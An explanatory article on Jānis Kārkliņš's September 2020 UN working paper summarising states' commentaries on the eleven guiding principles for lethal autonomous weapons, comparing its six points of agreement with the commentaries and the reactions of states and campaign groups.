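# The 2020 commonalities paper by Jānis Kārkliņš in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

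## Why did the chair ask states to write commentaries in 2020?

*Commonalities in national commentaries on guiding principles* (CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.1) is a United Nations working paper of September 2020 by Jānis Kārkliņš, Latvia's ambassador in Geneva. Kārkliņš chaired the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for the first part of that year. LAWS are roughly weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, though states have never agreed on a definition. In the spring, Kārkliņš invited states to explain in writing how they understood and applied eleven principles they had endorsed in 2019. The paper is his account of where their answers overlapped.

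### The treaty and the group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that entered into force in 1983. Its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. The main text provides a general framework, and the prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States can add a protocol when a new kind of weapon appears, and many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be such a protocol. At the end of 2020 the convention had 125 member states, formally called High Contracting Parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2021).

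CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is open to all CCW members, observer states, international organisations and campaign groups, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, their review of 2019 for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The group's mandate is to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" about LAWS. States deliberately kept it vague because, after three years of informal talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was.

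The group works by consensus, so a single delegation can block wording that nearly everyone else wants. In the 2019 debates, most states spoke of "human control" over weapons, but the United States preferred "human judgment". At its insistence, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from that year's final report, which annoyed Brazil and others. Delegates also agreed in 2019 to clarify and consider a framework for LAWS, but could not agree on whether to "develop" one. The United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), by that year's chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, records that they left the decision on that word to the annual meeting of CCW members. The annual meeting decided to include it.

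The quarrels over words reflect a disagreement about whether international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, is enough to deal with autonomous weapons. Everyone accepts that IHL applies to these weapons. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's review of 2020, Laura Bruun lists Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that think it is enough, and Brazil and Venezuela among those that think it is not.

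IHL requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to take precautions. People have to make these judgments. Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a bloc of more than 120 mostly developing states, worry that commanders cannot make them if they cannot reasonably predict what a weapon will do. States in the other camp answer that testing, training and legal advice can deal with unpredictability, and some add that a more precise weapon could spare civilians.

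By the end of 2019, the proposals ranged from a legally binding instrument (a treaty or a new CCW protocol) to no new legal measures at all, with a political declaration and better national checks on new weapons in between. A body that needs consensus probably could not have chosen between them, but it could write down what nobody disputed.

### The eleven Guiding Principles

In 2018 the group drew up ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, now lettered (c), and CCW members endorsed all eleven that November. In the list below, (a), (b), (c), (e) and (k) are close paraphrases because Kārkliņš's paper relies on them most, and the rest are shortened.

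- (a) IHL continues to apply in full to all weapons systems, including any LAWS that states may develop or use.
- (b) Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems, since accountability cannot pass to machines. States should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle.
- (c) Human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of weapons with these emerging technologies complies with applicable international law, IHL in particular. The interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. In deciding on its quality and extent, states should weigh a range of factors, among them the operational context and what the weapons system as a whole is like and can do.
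- (d) States must ensure accountability for emerging weapons, in part by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine, in accordance with its obligations under international law, whether that law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- (f) States that develop or buy such weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire them.
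- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying emerging technologies in any weapon.
- (h) States should consider using the technologies to help uphold IHL.
- (i) Policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technologies.
- (j) CCW talks and policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for the issue, within the convention's objectives and purposes, which seek a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

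According to an opening paragraph, states affirmed all this "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could agree to it. Principle (c) ties human involvement to legal compliance without specifying how much involvement compliance requires, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The November 2019 meeting also set the group's task for the next two years, which was to reach consensus recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of a "normative and operational framework" in time for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The group was to use the principles as one of its starting points. The phrase "normative and operational framework" is deliberately open enough to cover either a treaty or a booklet of good practices. Gjorgjinski called it "a hard-won space for consensus among many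 policy options".

### Were the principles a beginning or a result?

Campaign groups had distrusted the principles from early on. In March 2019, when only the ten draft principles existed, Docherty's *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* called them "an inadequate response" on behalf of Human Rights Watch. She argued that some, including those that are now (a) and (e), merely restated existing law, and that others used "responsibility" loosely, to mean legal responsibility in one place and human control in another. She also objected to spending an afternoon on the principles instead of the competing proposals, because she thought this prejudged the group's direction.

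*Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), which Richard Moyes wrote for the British organisation Article 36, went through the final text line by line that November. Moyes thought (a) rebutted a position no state had ever taken, that IHL did not apply. It also left out human rights law, which matters when police rather than armies use a weapon. Principle (e) repeated a duty that already exists in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons and gives the organisation its name. Moyes found (c) useful, though only as "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He also pointed out that (k) makes the CCW *an* appropriate framework, when *the* would have been more confident wording.

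In May 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 160 organisations, wrote in its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) that the principles "were never supposed to be an end in themselves". These three critics should not count as three independent sources, because Article 36 shared a speaker with the Campaign at a conference that year and Human Rights Watch (2021) helped to prepare the Campaign's proposals for a treaty.

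Several governments thought states could already use the principles. France and Germany attached them to a declaration of their Alliance for Multilateralism, which encouraged "worldwide application" of all eleven. Moyes suspected that this let the two governments claim to have delivered the political declaration they had promised without writing anything new. Bruun reports that Finland and France considered the principles ready for use at the national level. The United States argued in the Department of Defense's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) that the principles could both serve as a foundation for the group's future work and guide states in developing and using the technology.

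The text partly supports both sides. Principles (i) and (j) refer to "potential policy measures" as still to come, which supports the critics. But (e) and (g) read like instructions that a defence ministry could follow immediately.

### What Kārkliņš asked for

Kārkliņš took over as chair for 2020 with this argument unresolved. He laid out his plan on 20 February at a seminar in Rio de Janeiro. FUNAG, the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation, published the speech in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020). He told the audience "I am not a magician" and said he could not make countries change their positions, only run a process in which they might decide to.

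The chair wanted to treat 2020 and 2021 as a single exercise. The group would end 2020 with a short procedural report and annex a draft of the 2021 final report, containing whatever states had agreed by then and placeholders for the rest. He also wanted LAWS to stay on the CCW's agenda whatever happened in 2021. He recalled that an earlier expert group, on cluster munitions, had ended without a result, after which the subject disappeared from the convention's agenda.

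Kārkliņš used the commentaries to make progress in between. He also covered human rights in Geneva, and he borrowed the idea from the human rights treaty bodies, committees that examine how states carry out a treaty and sometimes publish commentaries on particular provisions. He invited states to write commentaries on how they put the eleven principles into operation at home. He thought common approaches might emerge and give "some guidance for the possible framework going forward".

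The analogy is loose. A treaty body comments on binding obligations from outside the government concerned, whereas here governments would describe their own conduct under non-binding principles and the chair would compare the answers. Gjorgjinski's summary shows that in 2019 delegations had already discussed "operationalizing" the principles through national practice. The idea also suited a chair who needed consensus, since a state can describe what it does without first conceding anything about a treaty.

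In March, Kārkliņš circulated a non-paper, an informal document that commits no one. He wanted recommendations on the normative and operational framework, and as a step towards them, he formally asked each High Contracting Party on 24 March for a commentary or working paper about "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level", a request the Campaign quoted in its reply. According to the UN yearbook, the replies covered the status and role of the principles as well as national practice.

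Kārkliņš had a chance to defend the request at the Berlin Forum, which Germany held online on 1–2 April because of the pandemic. Geyer and Acheson (2020) give a detailed account in *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany’s online forum*, though they write for a member organisation of the Campaign and are open about their sympathies. Kārkliņš hoped that discussing common national approaches would lead to discussing an international framework. Speaking personally, he suggested that the group set aside technical discussion of weapons and focus on the understanding that humans should always remain in control of lethal force.

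Pamela Moraga of Chile argued against him. She said the principles were "minimum common denominators" written to guide the group's own work, and that states should not operationalize them at home. In her view, doing so would give the principles a binding status that nobody had agreed to, and would tilt the debate towards states developing autonomous weapons and away from those that wanted to prohibit them.

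Her first worry seems overstated, because describing a national practice does not turn a principle into law. The second is harder to dismiss, because governments with weapons programmes will have the most to report about how they apply rules on new weapons. The speakers in Berlin fitted her suspicion fairly well. Amanda Wall of the US State Department welcomed the request and maintained that existing law had no gap. David Walker of the British defence ministry also saw no gap, and objected that a treaty would be "applying prohibitions to a concept". France took a middle course. Mikaël Griffon wanted the group to examine principle (c) in detail, which every speaker in that session treated as central, and to exchange national experience on matters such as legal reviews.

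### The pandemic and the replies

The group had planned to meet on 22–26 June and 10–14 August, but COVID-19 prevented the June session. Kārkliņš sent a letter on 29 May, and states and civil society had until 1 August to submit commentaries, according to *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a page by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme that Geyer and Acheson write for. The August session did not take place as planned either, and the two sessions moved to 21–25 September and 2–6 November.

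Kārkliņš meant the commentaries to serve as material for negotiation. He was already consulting governments about them when he spoke in Rio in February, four months before the first session that the pandemic cancelled. Bruun presents the request as an effort to keep discussion going while the formal meetings were in doubt. The early consultations show that this can't be the whole explanation, but the commentaries did come to serve that purpose. With no meetings between March and September, they replaced much of the negotiation.

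Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the NAM and civil society organisations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 28 commentaries: 24 from single states, one from nine states jointly, and one each from the NAM, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign. Two of the nine states, Australia and Germany, also wrote their own commentaries, so the joint text adds seven states and brings the total to 31 states. Brazil, one of those seven, also sent two working papers.

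Late arrivals may explain part of the difference. Finland's paper reached the UN on 1 June, but Italy's and Israel's are dated 31 August and the American paper 1 September, all after the deadline. Bruun refers readers to the UN's meeting website and does not list the 23 she counted, so the two figures cannot be fully reconciled.

On either count, only about a quarter of the convention's members, or slightly fewer, submitted their own commentaries. They included the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France and Israel. India and Pakistan did not. Both belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, but its commentary is a poor guide to India's view because the movement calls for a legally binding instrument and India argued against one that September.

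The list is also evidence against the strongest version of Moraga's fear. Austria, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala and Mauritius all replied, and Chile itself signed the joint commentary. Some respondents also went beyond the question. Brazil used one of its papers to set out steps towards a binding protocol, and the Campaign devoted most of its commentary to what a treaty should contain.

Gjorgjinski replaced Kārkliņš as chair before the group discussed the replies. A letter of 27 August announced the change, and neither Bruun nor the UN yearbook gives a reason for it. Gjorgjinski had led the group in 2019, when it settled the final text of the principles. In its opening statement on 21 September, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US delegation thanked him for "stepping in". Kārkliņš's summary of the commentaries had come out on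 15 September, six days before the session opened.

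## What does the paper say states agree on, and do the commentaries bear it out?

The commonalities paper is the chair's own reading of the commentaries, and the group neither negotiated nor adopted it. Bruun reports in her SIPRI review that Kārkliņš listed, in paragraph 21, six areas of agreement that recurred in states' written contributions. She doesn't report how many states had to make a point before he counted it as common. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020), he also recalled the group's mandate to agree on possible recommendations.

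### Which commentaries could Kārkliņš have read?

The date of the paper matters because several important commentaries came in late. Reaching Critical Will gives 15 September, while the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gives 1 September. The later date is probably right. The UN list misdates one of Brazil's papers as October 2022, when the paper itself is dated 6 August 2020. The list may also have defaulted to 1 September if the commonalities paper was dated only "September 2020", which is how Bruun cites it.

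If Kārkliņš finished his paper on 15 September, he had two weeks to read the American commentary of 1 September. If he finished on 1 September, he can hardly have used it, and he had only a day to read Italy's and Israel's. In either case, he had at most a day to read the Non-Aligned Movement's paper unless he saw an earlier version, because Human Rights Watch dates it 14 September and the UN list dates it 16 September.

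Reaching Critical Will lists Russia's commentary without a date. Human Rights Watch counts it among the states' submissions before the September session, but that doesn't prove Kārkliņš had it in time. Article 36's analysis of the commentaries, *Autonomous weapons*, dates from the week of the session, but neither it nor Bruun reports whether he used Russia's. Whether he did matters because Russia alone could block any of the six points.

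Human Rights Watch also lists submissions from Colombia, Panama and Sweden that Reaching Critical Will does not, so they may have been late too. The Government of Canada's *Canada Commentary on the Guiding Principles* (2022) is on neither list and almost certainly came too late.

### The six points

In Bruun's summary, Kārkliņš found that states agreed on the following:

1. IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
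2. The Guiding Principles apply across the entire life cycle of a weapon.
3. States need to do further work to determine the "type and extent of human involvement or control" that compliance with the law requires.
4. States need national measures to ensure that they can use LAWS in compliance with international law.
5. In their legal reviews of weapons, states must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of the technology.
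6. The CCW continues to be the appropriate framework for work on the subject.

Bruun seems to have shortened the point about human involvement. Human Rights Watch (2020) told the group on 24 September that, according to the paper, the further work should also "respond to ethical concerns", and Article 36 reported the same. Both organisations had a reason to stress the phrase because they want ethics in the discussion, but they were addressing delegates who had the paper, so they are unlikely to have invented it.

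### How much of this was new?

The points on IHL and the CCW mostly restate what states had endorsed in 2019. The statement that IHL applies repeats principle (a). The commentaries support it, but they also show that this agreement settles little. The U.S. Department of Defense wanted the group to clarify what IHL requires by looking at how militaries have already used autonomous functions. In the two papers that FUNAG reprinted, Brazil wanted new rules instead.

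Principle (k) of the 2019 text calls the CCW "an appropriate framework", while Bruun's summary of Kārkliņš's paper calls it "the" appropriate framework. If Kārkliņš wrote "the", he went slightly further than the 2019 text, but the word may be Bruun's. States supported the forum for very different reasons. The United States praised it as a place for "substantive, non-politicized dialogue" that includes states with relevant practice and reports by consensus. Brazil wanted to negotiate a new protocol there.

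The life-cycle point goes slightly beyond the 2019 text. The principles already applied the idea to human responsibility in (b) and to human–machine interaction in (c), and under (g) risk assessments should run from design to deployment. Kārkliņš extended it to the principles as a whole, though it is hard to see what a weapon's life cycle has to do with (j), on peaceful uses of the technology, or with (k). Still, Canada's commentary fits what he meant. Canada wrote that it puts principle (a) into practice through legal reviews of all weapons, including those with autonomous functions, and by adhering to IHL throughout a weapon's life cycle.

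The chair asked states how they apply a set of principles at home, which nearly guaranteed the apparently new agreement on the need for national measures. Most governments would answer such a question by describing national measures and approving of them. The answers also don't show that states considered these measures enough. The United States offered testing, training and clear chains of command as good practices for the group to adopt. Brazil also wanted states to share their domestic policies and rules of engagement, but as a way to build confidence before they negotiated a protocol.

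Kārkliņš was more specific about legal reviews than principle (e), which calls for them but contains nothing particular to autonomy. According to Bruun, who cites paragraph 13, most delegations regarded these reviews as a critical step towards lawful use.

Bruun's summary describes the reviews as "required by Article 36" of Additional Protocol I, which conflicts with the American commentary. The United States is not a party to the protocol, denies that Article 36 reflects customary law (which would bind states outside the treaty) and calls its own reviews "a good practice". Either Bruun added the treaty reference or Kārkliņš claimed more agreement than there was. Principle (e) refers only to states' "obligations under international law", which avoids the problem.

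The United States was also lukewarm about the idea that the technology is unusual. It pointed out that militaries have used autonomous functions for decades, and suggested that reviewers compare a new weapon with existing lawful ones. Its advice still comes close to what Kārkliņš described. It recommended a fresh review when engineers modify a weapon or commanders plan to use it in a significantly different way, and wanted reviewers to learn a weapon's likely effects from realistic tests. Chile and Switzerland were more worried. Bruun reports that they cited the technical difficulty and secrecy of such reviews, and called for more information sharing. In its commentary, the United States accepted sharing "where appropriate", subject to national security and commercial confidentiality, so each government could still choose to share nothing.

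The point on human involvement adds the most. Principle (c) lists what states should consider when deciding the "quality and extent" of human–machine interaction, but Kārkliņš recorded that they don't yet know how much human involvement is necessary. He also brought back the word "control", which the United States had objected to in 2019, and made it acceptable by writing "involvement or control".

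The reference to ethical concerns is a smaller addition. None of the eleven lettered principles mentions ethics, but the recommendations that accompanied them in 2019 said "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group.

### Is human control only a means to an end?

Bruun cites paragraphs 11 and 12 for a fuller account of human control. She writes that states agreed that human control is a means of ensuring compliance with IHL and not an end in itself, that it depends heavily on context, and that governments can implement it through various national steps. They also agreed to treat it as a process running through the weapon's life cycle, not as a single action. She attributes these views to the paper "or" to the September meeting, so some of the wording may come from the discussion there.

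The commentaries support the claim about context well. *‘Autonomous’ weapons* (Minor, 2020), a fuller version of Article 36's analysis, lists Finland, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland among the states that thought the necessary level of control might vary with the weapon and the situation. Brazil agreed, and would allow more autonomy for defence against incoming missiles, where people have no time to react, and less for attacks in populated areas.

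The claim that control is only a means to legal compliance is much more doubtful. If it were true, a weapon that complied with IHL more reliably on its own would need less human control, and perhaps none. The United States leans toward this view. It lists automating target identification, tracking, selection and engagement among the ways to reduce risks to civilians.

Other respondents would not accept that conclusion. Human Rights Watch reports that in September, Ireland cited the joint commentary by nine states when it told the group that human control is "intrinsically linked" to ethical and moral considerations. Brazil wanted to prohibit some categories of weapon on ethical grounds, and argued that "human sensibility" has a role in decisions that take lives. These states value human control partly for its own sake. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Kārkliņš's point that further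 work should respond to ethical concerns, which implies that legal compliance might not be enough.

### Where states still disagreed

Bruun writes that the commonalities paper "revealed" continuing divisions, including one over the status of the Guiding Principles, which the NAM, unlike Finland and France, wanted further work on. For this she cites the commentaries and the session recordings, not the paper itself. The disagreement is real, but Kārkliņš may not have described it that way, particularly if he finished his paper before the NAM's arrived.

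She calls three other questions more divisive: how to ensure compliance with the law, what kind and degree of human–machine interaction is needed, and how to prevent an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and nobody is legally answerable. Accountability appears in principles (b) and (d) but in none of the six points.

In its paper, the United States proposed that the group affirm the responsibility of states and individuals, but also that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Brazil wanted accountability specifically for unintended results. It suggested, among other things, that a supervisor should have to enter a password before a weapon could switch from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode, presumably so that someone could be identified afterwards. But according to Bruun, both governments, like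 Germany, suggested that the group consider the accountability of designers and developers.

### What "involvement or control" covers over

The phrase "involvement or control" covers positions that differ on what a human must do and on whether states need new law. Five of these positions are compared below. The American and Brazilian wording comes from those countries' own papers. The European example is the nine-state joint commentary, as Human Rights Watch quotes it. Five of its signatories are European (Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg), and the others are Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand. Reaching Critical Will's list misspells Austria as "Austrialia", but Australia did not sign.

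The wording of the British position comes from two letters. The UK Ministry of Defence (2021) wrote one to campaigners, and the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) wrote the earlier one, quoting the government while disagreeing with it. Minor and Human Rights Watch describe the Non-Aligned Movement's paper.

| Respondent | What is required of humans | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons should "effectuate the intent of commanders and operators" to comply with IHL | Agree on good practices |
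| Brazil | "Human control", not "subjective concepts" such as judgment and intent | Negotiate a new CCW protocol |
| United Kingdom | "Interaction between humans and machines" across the life cycle | Exchange good practice; existing framework "more than sufficient" |
| NAM | Machines should not make life-and-death decisions | Negotiate a treaty with "prohibitions and regulations" |
| Nine states | Control that allows "human supervision and intervention", with limits in time and space | Consider a structure of positive and negative obligations |

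In its commentary, the United States avoids adopting the phrase "human control". It describes three uses of autonomy: to hit a target that an operator has chosen, to help an operator choose, and to let the weapon select and engage targets the operator did not know about when activating it. It considers even the third lawful if the weapon either operates in an area that is itself a military objective or recognises military objectives reliably enough, the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and the attacker takes feasible precautions. Monitoring the weapon while it operates is one precaution an attacker "may" take. Operators should have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but much of the human contribution comes earlier, in engineering, testing and training.

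Brazil thought this was not enough. It distinguished human judgment, which concerns when and under what doctrine to employ a weapon, from human control, which concerns the weapon's operation. An operator may judge well and still not know exactly what, when and where the weapon will strike once it is on its way. Brazil said self-learning software makes this worse because the machine's behaviour may depart from what the user intended. It concluded that humans must be able to supervise an attack, intervene in it and deactivate it.

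The two governments might agree on some existing kinds of weapon. The American example of a system that selects its own targets is an active protection system, which shoots down incoming projectiles, and Brazil's exception for missile defence would probably cover it. They would disagree about a weapon sent to search a large area for enemy vehicles. The United States could approve one that was reliable and unlikely to cause excessive harm. Brazil would also want a person able to stop it, and the nine states would add limits on where and for how long it could operate. All of them could still sign a sentence about determining the necessary "involvement or control".

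The British position is closer to the American one than its vocabulary suggests. The UK Campaign welcomed the government's recognition that human control is central to the international work, but worried that British thinking focused too much on research and development and too little on particular decisions on the battlefield. The Ministry replied that the group should examine the life cycle "from development right through to end use". That includes the battlefield, but the Ministry's letter does not say what control a commander must have there. Bruun reports that Britain and the United States preferred the term "human–machine teaming", which does not specify whether the human or the machine decides.

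The NAM's position shows another weakness. Asking how much human involvement is necessary suggests that any weapon would be acceptable with enough of it. States that want prohibitions believe they should not have certain weapons at all, and the six points neither reflect nor reject that belief.

"Further work" is just as broad a term. The United States took it to mean that the group should elaborate good practices. Brazil took it to mean starting negotiations, arguing that "the extraordinary speed of the weaponization of AI" left no time for years of hesitation. Kārkliņš was right that states agreed the question needed work, but they didn't agree on what kind.

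### Article 36's reading of the same texts

In a review for Article 36, Minor found more detail in 30 commentaries and working papers than the six points convey. At least 14 mentioned limits on where or for how long a weapon could operate. At least 14 mentioned technical safeguards such as communication links, recall and self-destruction, and more than ten discussed whether users could predict what a weapon would do. Switzerland was concerned about systems that might "evolve" and Sweden about systems that might "set their own goals". Switzerland also proposed restricting a weapon's target profile (the pattern of sensor data it treats as a target) according to the weapon's surroundings.

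Fourteen of the 30 respondents, nearly half, had already suggested what control might consist of. That is a lot of support for a specific measure, but it falls well short of general agreement, so Kārkliņš had a reason to leave such measures out of a list of commonalities. Leaving them out made the list safer but less informative, because a reader of the six points alone would not learn of these suggestions.

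Minor was looking for material that could support the treaty Article 36 wants, which would ban weapons that target people or that their users can't meaningfully control. Some of what she found is thin. For example, she found states that wanted to limit the types of target, but acknowledged that they did not necessarily discuss which types. She also warned that citing a state did not mean it supported her proposals or shared her interpretation of its text. Her endnotes give examples from many governments, but none from Russia, China or the United Kingdom.

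She agreed with Kārkliņš that the need for further collective work on human control was a key point of agreement, and thought it significant that states generally saw this as the core of the task. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because her endnote for the point cites his paper. The examples she gathered herself are better evidence. They show that many states were working on the same question and that some had already proposed answers the United States had not accepted.

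## How did states and campaign groups respond in September 2020?

### A session in doubt until the last week

The session of 21–25 September went ahead after the pandemic had forced two postponements. A dispute over the format could have caused a third, according to Reaching Critical Will's *September E-News* (2020). Under the planned hybrid format, each delegation could send one person to a physically distanced room at the Palais des Nations in Geneva, and everyone else would take part online. No CCW meeting had allowed remote participation before, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted in *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020).

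Bruun reports that most states, including France and the United States, supported meeting online or in hybrid form. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela criticised the idea, citing time differences and some delegations' lack of technology. Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person. These worries were reasonable because the body works by consensus, and delegates who lose their connection can't object to a decision. But Bruun thinks some states, Russia in particular, may have used the argument over formalities to halt the process.

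Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela took part anyway. Russia did not, and later denied that the session had any official status, although the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs records it as the group's first session of 2020. Russia had sent a commentary, but it was not there to accept or dispute Kārkliņš's interpretation of the replies. Bruun points out that nobody can assume Russia shared any goodwill the other delegations showed that week.

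Attendance was low. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020) reports that 56 states attended, compared with an average of 90 at the eight earlier meetings, and attributes the drop to registration opening only days beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) reports that 56 of the convention's 125 member states attended. The Campaign's list differs slightly because it includes Egypt, which has signed the convention but not joined it, and omits Latvia, although Latvia's Kārkliņš spoke. Replacing Egypt with Latvia would give 56 member states.

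### The afternoon of 23 September

Kārkliņš, the former chair, presented his paper on the Wednesday afternoon. The speaking log, the United Nations' *2020 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE)* (2020), shows that he spoke for 16 minutes. Human Rights Watch replied before any government did, and 19 states followed over the next hour and a half. Kārkliņš answered twice, after Mexico and after Chile.

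Algeria, Bulgaria, India and Pakistan were among the 19 that spoke. None of them had sent its own commentary, so the paper could not have covered their individual views. China, Germany and the United Kingdom had sent commentaries but did not speak.

The log records only names and times, so it doesn't show which governments liked the paper. Switzerland spoke longest, for seven minutes. Human Rights Watch quotes the recording for two of the 19 speakers. Ireland repeated the nine-state proposal for "spatial and temporal limits" on a weapon's operation. It said such limits would ensure that commanders' decisions at the planning stage, including their legal assessments, still held while the weapon carried out the attack.

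Chile proposed two prohibitions, one on weapons "that cannot be controlled by humans" and one on weapons "that make life-or-death decisions". It asked for more than Kārkliņš had listed, but neither quotation is a judgment of his paper.

### A basis for elaborating the principles

The European Union gave the clearest endorsement. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), its delegation said that the commonalities "set forth a number of areas of consensus" and were a good basis for further discussion. The word "consensus" overstated the level of agreement, since the group had not adopted the paper.

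The EU also had to speak for governments that disagreed. Austria wanted to start negotiating a treaty, while France and the Netherlands thought it was too early. The statement therefore based any future framework on existing IHL, "without prejudice to future developments or additions to these rules". The EU wanted next steps that both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept: a common understanding of the type and degree of human–machine interaction, more commentaries, and voluntary guidance documents for interested states.

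The United States had a more definite plan. In its opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the delegation thanked Kārkliņš and said the group was starting with "a substantial body of work". It then named six subjects from its commentary for possible recommendations: what IHL requires, how state and individual responsibility applies, how the technology could help armed forces comply with IHL, and good practices for accountability, human–machine interaction and legal reviews. Two of these subjects concern responsibility and accountability, which Kārkliņš's points leave out. The delegation put the most weight on existing law, arguing in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) that understanding how IHL applies was critical to implementing the other principles, including those on human responsibility and legal reviews.

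On 24 September, the group debated what form its work should take. In its statement on that item, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the US delegation cited Kārkliņš's remark in his presentation that form must follow function. It argued that states should settle the substance before deciding whether the result would be a treaty or something else. The delegation described the idea as a theme of its own that Kārkliņš had "also mentioned". His remark doesn't show that he sided with the United States, since someone who wants a treaty can also agree that its contents matter more than its title.

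The United States also told the same meeting that nothing so far had persuaded it that a treaty was needed. It worried that states would codify conclusions that new technology soon made obsolete. It preferred formats that states could keep refining, such as good practices under each principle and a longer catalogue of risks and ways to reduce them.

The US delegation also rejected the view, defended by Chile's Pamela Moraga in Berlin, that the principles existed only to guide the group's own work. It said CCW members had endorsed them in 2019 to begin "a broader process" that would give states something they could use. Sri Lanka told the group the same day that the principles were not meant to be the regulatory framework and were not sufficient for it.

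### Human Rights Watch's own commonalities

Bonnie Docherty, who had called the draft principles inadequate in 2019, thanked Kārkliņš and credited the commentaries with producing more substantive discussion. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Commonalities*, she then set out what she thought states had in common, based on the week's speeches and the commentaries.

She said at least three-quarters of states had focused on human control as central to human–machine interaction, and had named many of the same components of control. These components are the operator's knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, technical features such as reliability and a way to intervene after activation, and limits on where, when and against what a weapon may operate. She did not think any single component was enough. Some states wanted a framework that combined prohibitions with positive obligations, meaning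 duties to keep control over the weapons that remained legal.

The three-quarters figure looks high. Human Rights Watch reported the following year that at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke had used the term "human control", which is about two-thirds. The two figures may measure slightly different things, since a state can focus on control without using the phrase, and Docherty was speaking halfway through the week. At least 16 states referred to "meaningful human control", but that count includes any that only mentioned it as a term other states used.

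France, India, Japan and the Netherlands are among the 30 states on the list, but Bruun also lists all four among the states that opposed moving to treaty negotiations. So a government could insist on human control and still not want a treaty. Combining prohibitions with obligations comes much closer to a treaty, but Docherty attributed that idea only to "some states".

Her claim about the components was better supported. France, Austria and Costa Rica supported limits on time and place, and France also wanted communication links maintained throughout a weapon's deployment. At least 12 states, including France and India, said that people need to understand how a system works. These ideas therefore had support on both sides of the argument over a treaty.

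### Chile's rival list

Chile went further still and included the need for legally binding rules in its list of what it considered the core commonalities. It also listed that the use of LAWS is subject to IHL, international criminal law, international human rights law and the Martens Clause, an old formula for judging conduct by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". Bruun dates the list to 24 September, so it probably built on the prohibitions Chile had proposed the day before in reply to Kārkliņš.

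According to Bruun, most states welcomed Chile's attempt to find consensus, but not all of them accepted the list. She doesn't name the states that objected or give their reasons. The item on binding rules would have been reason enough to object, since several governments opposed a treaty. Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that week that a treaty would be counterproductive because of the benefits they saw in the technology. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reports that France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States called moves towards a treaty "premature".

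Other parts of the list should have been easier to accept. Every CCW member had joined a treaty whose preamble contains a form of the Martens Clause. Human rights law was an addition to the Guiding Principles, which Moyes had criticised in 2019 for leaving it out. Chile might have got further by listing only the applicable law, but that list would have left out what Chile most wanted.

### The case for a treaty

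Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch spoke for the Campaign on 24 September. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward*, she used Kārkliņš's paper as evidence, citing its finding that human involvement or control needed further work. She concluded that states still doubted whether existing law was sufficient after more than seven years of talks (the CCW's own had begun in 2014), and that a new treaty was therefore "the only logical outcome".

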